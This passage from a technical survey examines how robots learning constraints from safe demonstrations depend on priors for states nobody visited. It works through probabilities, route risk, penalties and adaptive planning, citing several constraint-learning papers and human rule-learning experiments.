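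This might help to explain a result in the benchmark's appendix. Liu and colleagues tested whether four methods could recover the least restrictive constraint that explained the expert's behaviour, using 7-by-7 grids with four different constraint maps. VICRL and two of the other methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and were too large in most settings. VICRL and MECL, a maximum-entropy method also tested, both penalise large constraint sets, though Liu and colleagues found that the penalty had only a limited effect. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but they show that a robot can imitate the expert well with a wrong map of what is forbidden.

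Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, report a similar excess. They train a constraint network for a safety filter, which overrides a robot's controller only when its next action would be unsafe. Training pushes the network's output towards −1 on states the expert visits and towards 1 on states the filtered robot visits. In one test, a robot had to cross a square with a circular obstacle in the middle. After 150 demonstrations, the network correctly classified the obstacle as forbidden, but it also classified regions far from the expert's paths as forbidden.

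The network's output was zero everywhere before training, and a state counted as forbidden only at 0.6 or above. The outlying regions would therefore have counted as permitted if training had not changed the output there. Either the filtered robot went there during training, or the network extrapolated from places where it did go. Wrongly forbidding these regions had little effect in the test. With the final filter, the robot had no collisions and reached its goal in 81% of runs, compared with 86% for a filter trained on true safety labels. The mistake would have mattered more if the robot's task had been in the outlying regions.

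Yang and Sibai used thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the task, and found performance highly sensitive to this choice. They suggest using validation data to find a good value, but this can calibrate the threshold only for the places those data cover.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also uses Beta distributions but fits them by likelihood, without a prior term. Its network compares a new trajectory with each demonstration and adds up fractional counts of evidence for and against its feasibility. If all these counts were zero, the natural result would be a flat $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ distribution. At a confidence level of 70%, the method would then use the 30th percentile, a permissibility of 0.3. That would be a reasonably cautious default, but the training objective doesn't require the counts to be zero for unfamiliar trajectories. At the same confidence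 level, the method's violation rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robot tasks, but this tests the constraint only in states the trained robots visit.

### Violations from a learned model

Zhang and colleagues use Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) to learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. The method gets its negative examples from a dynamics model, a neural network trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.

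The method takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, makes 64 randomly perturbed versions of the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict where each version leads. It scores each version by adding the reward over the 24 steps to an estimate of the reward the robot could still collect afterwards. It labels versions that score higher than the expert's own actions as examples of violations. The constraint network then trains on these examples and on the demonstrations. On the demonstrations, an additional loss term encourages the network to satisfy an approximate form of the KKT conditions.

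Zhang and colleagues prove that every selected version breaks the constraint somewhere in the 24 steps if the expert's trajectory is the best one permitted and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. Chou and colleagues used the same reasoning for routes better than the demonstrated one. The proof doesn't show which steps break the constraint, but training raises the average constraint value over all 24, so training can also mark permitted states as forbidden.

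They checked this against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. In each task, at least 92% of the selected trajectories contained a violation. Between 75% and 100% of the individual states on these trajectories were violations, so up to a quarter of the states marked as forbidden were permitted.

They also trained versions of the constraint network with parts of the method removed, then measured how much of a separate dataset of less careful behaviour each version permitted.

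| Task | True constraint | Expert feasibility only | Generated violations only | KKT-based loss only | Full CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 43% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant with a joint-speed limit | 63% | 48% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper with a foot-angle limit | 45% | 47% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah with a blocked region | 51% | 43% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 46% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

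The "expert feasibility only" column is close to a direct measurement of an unstated prior. This version was trained only on demonstrated states, with a loss that pushes their constraint values towards zero, the border between permitted and forbidden. The values of other states fell on either side of zero. The network permitted between 43% and 48% of the dataset, whether the true share was 26% or 77%, and it ranked forbidden states above permitted ones about as often as chance would. It behaved much as if it had a prior that gave each state an even chance of being permitted, although nobody had chosen one for these robots.

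Small details of the loss can change these shares substantially. In a version that combined expert feasibility with generated violations, Zhang and colleagues removed the term that keeps constraint values near zero on demonstrated states. This raised the permitted share on the hopper task from 9% to 45% with the same data.

The full CF-KKT method reduced violations by 35% to 97% across the five tasks compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs a dataset of possibly unsafe behaviour, though on three of them there was a tradeoff with reward. In four two-dimensional mazes, the overlap between predicted and true forbidden regions (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. However, this comparison treated the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so the result is evidence that CF-KKT ranks places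 well, but not that it puts the boundary in the right place.

All of these tests involve constraints that make it harder to earn reward, either directly, as with a speed limit on a robot that earns reward for speed, or through the way the robot moves. Cell A is a constraint of this kind, and CF-KKT would probably find it, because a shortcut through A scores higher than the route the drivers took. But a detour into B, C, D or E scores lower than the drivers' routes, so the method discards it. The network's output for those four cells would then depend on how it extrapolates from A and the demonstrated routes.

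The dynamics model also introduces unstated assumptions, because its predictions away from the demonstrations are extrapolations too. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with loss weights that depend on the environment and the need for a known reward. When they replaced the known reward with a learned one, the ant with the joint-speed limit went from 15 to 89 violations per 1,000 steps. Training the learned reward to match the true reward's slope as well as its value lowered the rate only to 67.

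### Applying a prior where there are no data

None of these four training objectives contains a term for states that neither the demonstrations nor the simulated trajectories reach. A designer could add one to VICRL by drawing extra state-action pairs from a distribution $\mu$ over the whole environment and subtracting the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{(s,a) \sim \mu} \text{KL}\big[q(\phi \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big],$$

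where $\lambda$ sets its strength. With a $\text{Beta}(19,1)$ prior, the network would then have a reason to output a permissibility near 95% for a cell like D.

The designer would have to choose $\mu$ and $\lambda$ carefully. On a floor of cells, $\mu$ can cover every cell equally. But the benchmark's simulated ant has 113 numbers describing its state, and most random combinations of them are postures no ant could reach. A prior applied to such postures has little bearing on the states the robot might encounter. The strength of the prior also depends on the number of samples, because doubling the samples doubles the total penalty unless $\lambda$ is halved.

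A uniform pull towards permission can also weaken generalisation that the designer wants. If training on A has led the network to classify red flooring as forbidden, the new term pulls C back towards 95% permitted, just as it does D. To prevent this, the designer has to specify which states are likely to share a status, for example with a GP's kernel or a list of features.

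## One set of demonstrations under five priors: beliefs and route choices

A robot on the example floor can take opposite routes depending on which cells it assumes share a status. The table shows the probability that each of five learners assigns to each cell being forbidden. The learners watched the same 20 trips and differ only in their priors.

| Prior | A (red) | B (next to A) | C (red, far from A) | D (ordinary, far from A) | E (unique surface) |
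|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% | 99.93% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent, 50% | over 99.99% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gaussian process, 5% | 99.93% | 32% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Floor types, 5% per type | 99.93% | 0% | 99.93% | 0% | 5% |
| Prohibition by default, 95% | over 99.99% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All five learners agree about A because the Bayes factor of about 27,000 outweighs any of their starting beliefs. A learner that started at 5% ends at odds of about 1,440 to 1, and one that started at 95% ends at about 520,000 to 1. The three learners with independent priors keep their starting beliefs about the other four cells.

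The Gaussian process (GP) learner has a prior mean 1.645 standard deviations below zero, so each cell has a 5% chance of being forbidden ($g > 0$). If A and B are one length-scale apart, the correlation between their values of $g$ is 0.61. The probability that both are forbidden is the integral of their joint normal density over the region where both values are positive. *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models* (Bolin and Lindgren, 2012) describes ways to compute such integrals for many locations at once. For A and B the result is 1.6%, compared with 0.25% if the cells were independent. Dividing 1.6% by the 5% chance that A is forbidden gives a 32% chance that B is forbidden if A is.

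The 32% at B is lower than the 48% that the same prior mean gave at this distance earlier. That learner had observed $g = 1$, while this one knows only that $g$ is positive at A. Under this prior, a forbidden cell's value averages only 0.42. Permitted cells that the drivers crossed near B would lower the 32% somewhat further. C, D and E are many length-scales away from A, so they stay at 5%.

The floor-type learner extends the ban on red flooring from A to C, treats the ordinary flooring of B and D as permitted, and keeps its prior for E.

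Before the trips, the learners in the first, third and fourth rows gave each of these cells a 5% chance of being forbidden. Their disagreement about B, C and D therefore comes entirely from how their priors link the cells.

### From a belief to a choice

Suppose a shortcut through one of these cells saves the robot 1 unit of time, and entering a forbidden cell costs 10. If $q$ is the probability that the cell is forbidden, the expected benefit of the shortcut is $1 - 10q$, so the robot should take it if $q$ is below 10%. In general, it should enter if

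$$q < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{penalty}}.$$

Other planners, such as the GP planner described earlier, limit the probability of breaking a constraint, however much time the route saves. The table shows which of the four no-evidence cells each learner would enter under each rule.

| Prior | Gain 1, penalty 10 | Chance limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% | B, C, D, E | none |
| Independent, 50% | none | none |
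| Gaussian process, 5% | C, D, E | none |
| Floor types, 5% per type | B, D, E | B, D |
| Prohibition by default, 95% | none | none |

If an errand can go through either B or C, the GP learner picks C and the floor-type learner picks B. A learner that still weights these two priors equally after the trips has a belief of 16% for B and 52% for C. It enters neither, although with either prior alone it would enter one of them.

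Wrongly entering B loses more than wrongly staying out. If the GP learner's 32% is the right probability that B is forbidden, a learner that believes 5% expects to gain 0.5 from the shortcut but loses 2.2 on average. If 5% is right, a robot that stays out gives up only 0.5. The gap is wider for C, where the red flooring has a 99.93% chance of being forbidden and a robot that enters it loses 9 on average.

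The penalty determines whether these disagreements change the learners' choices. For B, the GP learner and the independent 5% learner choose differently only if the penalty is between about 3 and 20 times the gain. With a smaller penalty both enter, and with a larger one both stay out. The floor-type learner enters B whatever the penalty, because it assigns exactly zero probability to B being constrained. If it also had the 5% prior on individual cells, it would stay out if the penalty exceeded 20 times the gain.

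Under the 1% limit, the independent 5% learner can't enter any of the four cells, though it would enter all of them under a penalty of 10. A designer might choose this prior because constraints are rare, then add a strict safety limit, and end up with a robot that never leaves the demonstrated routes. The learner would need a prior below 1% to enter even one no-evidence cell, and below about 0.1% per cell to take a route through ten of them.

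### The risk of a whole route

A robot usually has to cross several cells, and the risk of a route depends on how the cells' statuses are related as well as on each cell's probability of being forbidden. For example, a route might cross ten no-evidence cells, each with a 5% chance of being forbidden. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 40%, as before. If they are either all forbidden or all allowed, it is 5%. It reaches its maximum of 50% if at most one of them can be forbidden, as under a prior that allows a single small obstacle.

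The floor-type learner can hold both of the first two beliefs in the same building. A route through ten cells with E's surface carries a 5% risk, while a route through ten cells with ten different unfamiliar surfaces carries a 40% risk. For the GP learner, the distance between cells has a similar effect. If all ten cells fit within one length-scale, the risk is between 5% and 9% by Rice's formula. If neighbouring cells are a full length-scale apart, it is roughly 30%.

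Whether correlation between cells matters depends on how violations are penalized. The expected number of forbidden cells on the route is 0.5 in every case, because expectations add regardless of correlation. If each forbidden cell carries a penalty of 10, the expected loss is therefore always 5. But if the first violation ends the trip with a single penalty of 10, the expected loss is 4 when the cells are independent and 0.5 when they are either all forbidden or all allowed. With a gain of 1, the robot should take the route only when the expected loss is 0.5.

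Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, make the same point about physical collisions. They distinguish three situations:

- In a mine where rocks keep falling, a collision at one moment may be nearly independent of a collision at the next.
- A boat in a minefield risks a collision only in the new stretch of water it covers at each step.
- A pillar in an unmapped warehouse has a fixed position that the robot doesn't know. The risk is then the probability that the pillar stands anywhere in the area the robot sweeps through.

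A prohibition is like the pillar in that it doesn't change from moment to moment. If the robot crosses cell C on ten errands, the chance of at least one violation is therefore still 5%. A planner that treated each crossing as an independent 5% risk would calculate that chance as about 40%, though it would get the expected number of violations right.

Robots often store their beliefs about obstacles in an occupancy grid, which gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Planners commonly combine these probabilities as if the cells were independent, so the calculated collision risk depends on the size of the cells. *Lambda-Field* (Laconte, Debain and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where every cell has a 10% chance of being occupied. A path through four small cells has a 34% collision risk, but the same path through two large cells has a 19% risk. Paiola and colleagues point out that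 the calculated risk of any path approaches 100% as the planner divides it into smaller steps without lowering the probability for each step.

Laconte and colleagues solve this by storing a density $\lambda$ of expected collisions per unit of area. The risk of a path is then

$$1 - e^{-\int_{\text{path}} \lambda(x)\,dx},$$

where the integral covers the area the robot passes over. *SAFARI* (2026), which concerns autonomous risk inspection, describes the same representation. On the ten-cell route, it would give a 40% risk whether the designer divided the floor into ten cells or a thousand. However, it still assumes that separate areas are independent, so it can't represent ten cells that stand or fall together.

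*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) presents a planner that predicts where several moving obstacles will be and combines their probabilities by assuming the obstacles are independent. That assumption may be reasonable for people walking to different places, but ten patches of the same unfamiliar flooring are likely to share one rule.

A map of cells that each look safe can mislead for a related reason. Bolin and Lindgren consider all locations where a quantity such as air pollution exceeds a limit with, say, 95% probability. The probability that it exceeds the limit at all of them is generally lower. Their method finds a region that meets the required probability as a whole by adding locations in order, recalculating the joint probability after each one, and stopping before it falls too low. On the example floor, a learner that requires 90%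 joint safety could add only two no-evidence cells under an independent 5% prior. If the cells were either all safe or all unsafe, it could add all of them. A robot, however, needs only the cells on its route to be safe.

Bayesian constraint-learning methods that return only the mean constraint lose the information needed for this calculation. For the ten cells, the mean is 5% in each cell, whether the route's true risk is 5% or 40%. A planner given only these means has to assume how the cells are linked, and its assumption may contradict the prior that produced them.

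Drawing whole constraint maps from the posterior can keep the links. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* draws complete constraint functions from a GP, but uses them to choose new demonstrations. A planner could instead calculate the share of draws in which a route is clear. It would need many draws to enforce a strict risk limit, because a route with a 2% chance of being blocked still has about a 13% chance of being clear in all of 100 draws.

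### A high prior or a high penalty

Suppose two robots both stay out of C. The first believes there is a 95% probability that C is forbidden, and its penalty for entering a forbidden state is 10. The second believes the probability is 5%, and its penalty is 10,000. Both would gain 1 by crossing C, so the first stays out if the probability is above 10%, and the second if it is above 0.01%.

The camera from the earlier example then sends independent reports that C is clear, each with a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of permission. After two reports, the first robot's belief that C is forbidden is 4.5%, so it enters. The second robot's belief is 0.013%, which is still above its threshold, so it waits for a third report even though it is far more confident than the first robot that C is safe.

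The strength of evidence a robot needs before it enters is

$$\text{Bayes factor for permission} > \text{prior odds of prohibition} \times \left(\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{gain}} - 1\right).$$

This comes to 171 for the first robot and 526 for the second. With a penalty of 3,250, the second robot would also need 171, and the two would enter C after the same reports. So an observer who sees only when a robot enters a cell may be unable to tell whether its designer chose a high prior or a high penalty.

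But the choice affects whether the robot looks for evidence. Suppose either robot can give up 0.1 in reward to inspect C and learn for certain whether it is permitted. The first robot assigns a 5% probability to C being permitted, so the inspection is worth only 0.05 to it and it doesn't inspect. The second assigns a 95% probability, so the inspection is worth 0.95 and it does inspect. If C is permitted, the second robot starts using the shortcut, but the first may never do so.

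The robots also react differently when the stakes change. If engineers pad the second robot so that its penalty drops to 10, it enters C. The first robot already has a penalty of 10 and stays out. If the errand becomes more valuable instead, the first robot crosses once the gain exceeds 9.5, and the second only once it exceeds 500. A designer who wants caution because accidents are severe should put that severity into the penalty, because a robot with an inflated prior will stay just as cautious when accidents become less severe.

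BICRL and the algorithm of Papadimitriou and Brown represent constraints and penalties separately. But the penalty they infer reflects how bad the demonstrator considered a violation, which may differ from what an accident would cost the robot's owner.

Both methods then report the most probable values, a step that Liu and colleagues describe for BICRL. If a cell has a 5% chance of being forbidden, it is most probably permitted, so the planner applies no penalty there. With a penalty of 10,000, the planner leaves out an expected loss of 500. To act on the second robot's preferences, it needs to use the 5% probability.

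### Planning with a belief and revising it on the way

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a planner that keeps the whole belief and updates it while the robot moves. The paper describes the unsafe set with parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of a box's sides. The designer chooses a prior $p(\theta)$. The learner then finds the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all values of $\theta$ under which every demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it.

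The method assumes that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint in $\mathcal{F}$ and impossible under any other. The belief after the demonstrations is therefore the prior restricted to $\mathcal{F}$:

$$b(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal{F}} p(\theta')\,d\theta'} \ \text{ for } \theta \in \mathcal{F}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

To find $\mathcal{F}$, the algorithm searches for the largest box of consistent parameters, removes it, and repeats until none are left. If the unsafe set is a union of boxes, this takes a finite number of rounds.

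The safety of a planned trajectory is the total probability of the constraints that the entire trajectory satisfies, so the planner uses a joint probability. One version searches for the safest plan. Another minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. If the exact calculation is too hard, the planner draws a finite sample of constraints from the belief.

As the robot moves, a bump sensor, laser scanner or torque sensor may show that some states are safe or unsafe. The learner removes the parameters that conflict with the observation, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and plans again. It can also prepare contingency plans for places where the current plan might fail.

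In an experiment by Chou and colleagues, a single demonstration revealed the left, right and bottom sides of a box, but not its top. They planned trajectories with a uniform prior over the box's parameters and with a prior proportional to the box's size. The trajectories under the second prior stayed further from the box, because that prior gives more probability to large boxes.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the box could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres tall. Under the uniform prior, a drone that flies over it at 9 metres has a 10% risk of hitting it. If the prior probability is instead proportional to height, the risk is 19%, and the drone would have to fly at about 9.5 metres to reduce it to 10%.

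The main experiments used the uniform prior. In the first, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, after a single demonstration. The adaptive planner averaged 0.54 violations per run. The "scenario" planner, which sampled possible constraints and tried to satisfy as many as it could, averaged 1.30. The optimistic planner, which avoided only states that were certainly unsafe, averaged 9.10.

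In the second experiment, a quadrotor flew through a maze after five demonstrations that showed there were five obstacles but revealed little about their size. The adaptive planner's control effort averaged 1.28, compared with 5.51 for an optimistic planner that tended to explore a dead end. A planner that avoided every possibly unsafe state, as the safe-set methods do, needed 6.29. To avoid collisions, the adaptive planner entered uncertain space only if it could detect the danger and brake in time, so much of its advantage depended on its sensors.

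These results are strong evidence that planning with a belief can beat both optimistic and worst-case planning when the belief is right. They don't test whether the belief is right, because the researchers drew the true constraints for both quadrotor experiments uniformly from $\mathcal{F}$, as the planner assumed, so the predictions matched the outcomes closely. In the payload experiment, the first plan satisfied 69.1% of the possible constraints, and the predicted frequencies of zero, one, two or more violations agreed with those in 500,000 simulated trials. In a real building, where obstacles don't follow the designer's prior, the predictions could be much less accurate.

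The third experiment came closer to testing a wrong prior. A robot arm with seven joints had to move around a shelf after two demonstrations, and its prior allowed only one box. The arm hit a second box. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the learner switched to a model with two boxes, planned again, and reached its goal.

The arm's joints moved by a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations or the box model and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. Chou and colleagues say the optimistic planner's route was long because it treated neighbouring movements as unrelated. After each collision it tried another path close by, which the shelf usually blocked as well. But this planner also lacked the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption.

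The method is slow when an observation is ambiguous. The arm's sensors showed only that some part of its end had touched something, and working out which constraints were consistent with one such contact took 30 minutes. A robot also can't sense many prohibitions. If it drives onto flooring reserved for pedestrians, it won't feel a bump, so it can finish the trip without learning that it broke a rule.

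A correct observation can lead to a bad update if the prior is too narrow. Suppose someone tells the robot on the example floor that C is permitted. The learner with the independent 5% prior changes only its belief about C. The floor-type learner concludes that red flooring is permitted everywhere, including at A, so its probability that A is forbidden falls to zero. Its prior contains no other explanation for why the drivers avoided A, so it has to treat the absence of visits as a coincidence. If its prior also included the 5% chance that each individual cell is forbidden, the probability that A is forbidden would still be 99.93% after the same news, because the drivers could have had a reason to avoid that cell in particular.

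## What evidence could favour one prior over another

A designer can compare two priors by how probable each made the demonstrations before anyone recorded them. For a prior $P$, this is the average likelihood over all constraint sets:

$$P(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_C P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\,P(C).$$

The ratio of two such averages is a Bayes factor between the priors. Suppose the drivers on the example floor crossed 30 cells with ordinary flooring. The independent 5% prior gave a probability of $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, that all 30 would be permitted. The floor-type prior gave 95%, so the trips favour it by about 4.4 to 1.

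This doesn't support extending the ban on red flooring to cell C, because another prior predicts the trips just as well as the floor-type prior and leaves C at 5%. Under that prior, all ordinary cells share one status, while each red cell's status is independent of the others. The trips settle the status of only one red cell, so they can't show whether red cells share a status.

### Rare, clustered or tied to features

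To test a link between cells, the learner needs to know the status of at least two cells that the link would connect. Suppose new errands reveal whether three more red cells, all far apart, are forbidden. Under the prior that allows bans on both floor types and single cells, a ban on red flooring had a 51% probability after the original trips. The probability that all three new cells are forbidden is therefore also about 51% under this prior, compared with 1 in 8,000 under the independent prior. If all three are forbidden, the Bayes factor is about 4,100 in favour of the link.

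If drivers cross any of the three cells, there can't be a general ban on red flooring. This favours the independent prior by a Bayes factor of only about 2, because the other prior already assigned a 49% probability to red flooring being permitted.

Testing whether constraints cluster takes more pairs of cells. The Gaussian process (GP) learner gives the neighbour of a forbidden cell a 32% chance of being forbidden, while the independent learner gives it 5%. If later errands reveal the status of ten such neighbours and three are forbidden, the Bayes factor is about 25 in favour of clustering, assuming the pairs are independent. But this count probably understates how much constraints cluster, because drivers can reveal a permitted neighbour by crossing it, while a forbidden one may be hidden inside an obstacle that nobody has a reason to enter.

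The original trips also can't show how rare constraints are across the whole floor, because they reveal whether a cell is constrained only if it was useful for those errands. More varied errands would help answer all three questions.

### Demonstrations with many goals

A state that is useless for one task may be on the best route for another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference between tasks to learn constraints that apply to all of them. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method assumes that the learner knows each task's reward.

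The method repeats two steps. First, it trains a policy $\pi_k$ for each task $k$ to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. It then looks for a constraint function $c$ that assigns high costs to these policies and low costs to the demonstrators' policies $\pi^E_k$. Apart from a term that keeps the search stable, it maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^E_k, c)\big),$$

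where $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. With a single task, the method can increase this sum by putting a cost on every place the demonstrator left alone. With several tasks, a cost on a corridor that one demonstrator ignored also counts against any other demonstrator who used it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but received a penalty of 1 for each step inside them. The ten tasks started on the left side and ended at various cells in the rightmost column. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed, but one network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

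The experiment shows that varied goals can correct a learner that forbids too much. It provides less evidence about the prior's predictions for states that no task gives a reason to enter, because Kim and colleagues report performance on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. A stronger test would train on nine tasks, check the predictions on the tenth, and repeat this for each task. The tenth demonstrator's best route would include some states that the first nine had no reason to enter, so priors that make different predictions about those states would get different scores. Holding back individual trips wouldn't work as well, since the remaining trips for the same task would cover much of the same ground.

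Experts' goals must vary widely for their demonstrations to determine a constraint fully. Kim and colleagues prove that a soft constraint can be identified, up to its scale, from as many suitable expert policies as there are pairs of state and action, which would be 400 policies for a floor of 100 cells with four possible moves in each. Each expert must be optimal and held back by the constraint, and no expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider identifying the constraint this way too strong a goal for realistic problems.

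They offer a weaker guarantee for a robot whose future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. With enough tasks, the learned constraint gives policies that, on average, are nearly as safe as the demonstrators' and earn nearly as much. Apart from a constant factor, the number of tasks needed is

$$\log\!\left(\frac{M}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate constraints, $T$ is the length of a trip, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in estimating the average excess cost. For ten-step trips, 1,000 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 1, the expression comes to about 4,000 tasks. The maze needed only ten, so the bound may be very loose for some problems.

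An average over tasks can also hide a dangerous mistake. If only one errand in 10,000 goes past C, a learner that is wrong about C will still do well on average. In a warehouse where a single violation could injure someone, the designer would need to ask for errands past C instead of waiting for them to occur.

### Transfer to new environments

Moving a robot to another building also makes new places attractive. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to prepare for such a move: inferring a constraint and transferring it, or adding a correction term to the known reward and transferring the corrected reward. They found that the second method, called inverse reward correction, needs fewer samples, but the corrected reward may fail to keep the robot safe in the new environment. Transferring the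 constraint greatly reduces this problem, and they derive conditions under which it leads to a nearly optimal policy.

A penalty can transfer badly between tasks when the constraint is soft. Suppose drivers may spend an average of 3 seconds per trip close to pedestrians. One errand earns 2 units of reward for each second spent there, and another earns 5. A robot with a penalty of 3 per second will avoid pedestrians completely on the first errand and stay near them as long as it can on the second. It won't use the allowance as the drivers do on either errand. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single penalty shared across tasks may not exist even if the learner knows the rewards. Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method because the method scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

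These findings favour carrying over a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. They don't show whether constraints are rare, clustered or tied to features. A transfer experiment could test that if researchers recorded errors separately for places like C, which demonstrators in the first environment had no reason to enter.

A constraint learned from demonstrations can also be misleading about which places are forbidden in themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) takes its title from a control theory term for the set of states from which a system will end in failure. Its introductory example is an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain where it would flip over. A fast vehicle has to turn away before it reaches such terrain, so its driver also avoids some harmless ground.

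In a warehouse, a robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If it approaches pillars at that speed, its demonstrations may suggest that a 2-metre strip in front of each pillar is forbidden. If this map of forbidden positions were transferred to a robot that brakes at 4 m/s², it would be too restrictive, because that robot needs only half a metre to stop. The map would not be restrictive enough for a robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² and needs 4 metres. The strips would also make prohibitions look clustered even if each pillar occupied a single cell.

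### Does silence mean permission?

Demonstrations show permitted behaviour but not whether other behaviour is permitted. People face a similar problem when they learn an incomplete set of rules, and several experiments have measured what they assume about cases the rules don't cover.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a book containing only two rules for the farm's mice. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, which the rules didn't mention.

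| Rules the adults read | Green barn is permissible (1 to 6) | Green barn is forbidden (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 |

Neither group of adults was given any information about the green barn, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions about it. Children aged 4 to 6 showed a similar but weaker pattern. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said the green barn was okay. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not, a result just short of statistical significance.

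Earlier results were less symmetrical. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to treat other acts as permitted. In two of its studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the permission learners' answers did not differ significantly from chance. In another study, with 93 participants, the two groups clearly differed. People who learned both kinds of rule were much closer to the prohibition group, which suggests some bias towards permission. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reported a similar bias, but it was weaker for acts that could cause harm.

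Nichols argues in *Closure*, a chapter of his book *Rational Rules*, that people could learn a default of permission through pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and picks informative examples. If the teacher lists prohibitions and doesn't mention a green barn, the barn is probably allowed. Some participants in experiments by Gaus and Nichols gave this reason themselves.

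The same reasoning fits the formula for avoided states. Let $h$ be the probability that a teacher who lists permitted places would have mentioned C if it were permitted. The teacher's silence then gives a Bayes factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

in favour of C being forbidden. With $h = 0.9$, the factor is 10, enough to raise a 5% belief to 34%. If the teacher lists prohibitions instead, and would have mentioned C with the same probability if it were forbidden, the factor of 10 favours permission and lowers the belief to 0.5%.

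A delivery driver isn't trying to teach the robot, so the relevant probability is $p$, the chance that the driver would have crossed C on the way somewhere, which is almost zero. But if a site manager drove around the building to show the robot everywhere it could go, the omission of C would be strong evidence. The two records could contain the same routes, so the learner has to know why each person drove them.

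The experiments therefore don't justify copying people's response to a list of permissions whenever a robot has only safe demonstrations. Delivery trips may be closer to a list of duties, since drivers go where their errands require. Stegall and colleagues also tested duties, telling 40 other adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. These adults rated the green barn 4.02 on average for permissibility, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, and 2.68 for forbiddenness, significantly below it. Of 33 children who heard similar rules, 23 said the green barn was not okay. So even people's default depends on who is learning and what they think the rules are for.

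Gaus and Nichols also argue that societies should treat unmentioned acts as permitted, because this lets people explore new circumstances. That is a reason to adopt a convention, and a warehouse could adopt one too. Suppose its managers promise to mark every forbidden cell, do so 99% of the time, and never mark permitted cells. The absence of a mark then gives a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of permission, so a 5% belief that an unmarked cell is forbidden drops to 0.05%. The belief about C would no longer depend on the prior alone, even though nobody had driven through C.

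### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can also request demonstrations that would be informative. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou present a method that does this with a GP. It starts with the boundary points and gradients that the existing demonstrations reveal, then repeats these steps:

1. It fits the GP and draws several possible constraint functions from the posterior.
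2. For each function, it finds the point on the predicted boundary where the GP's variance is highest.
3. It chooses start and goal positions so that an efficient path between them would probably press against the boundary at that point.
4. It asks the demonstrator for a path between these positions and adds the result to the data.

The third step depends on the obstacle's shape. If the boundary bulges outward, the method places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, so the shortest permitted route bends around it. If the boundary curves inward, this placement may not work, so the method also tries positions along the boundary's gradient. Because the shape is unknown, the method requests both kinds of demonstration.

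The start and goal positions can be risky. In the experiments, the method generally required only a 55% posterior probability that a start or goal was permitted, and in one search it required 30% for the start. A demonstrator who knows the constraint could refuse an unsafe request, and the refusal would also be useful evidence.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with one that chose demonstrations randomly. The table gives the percentage of sampled states that each method misclassified.

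| Simulated task | Chosen by the method | Chosen randomly |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04% | 2.12% |
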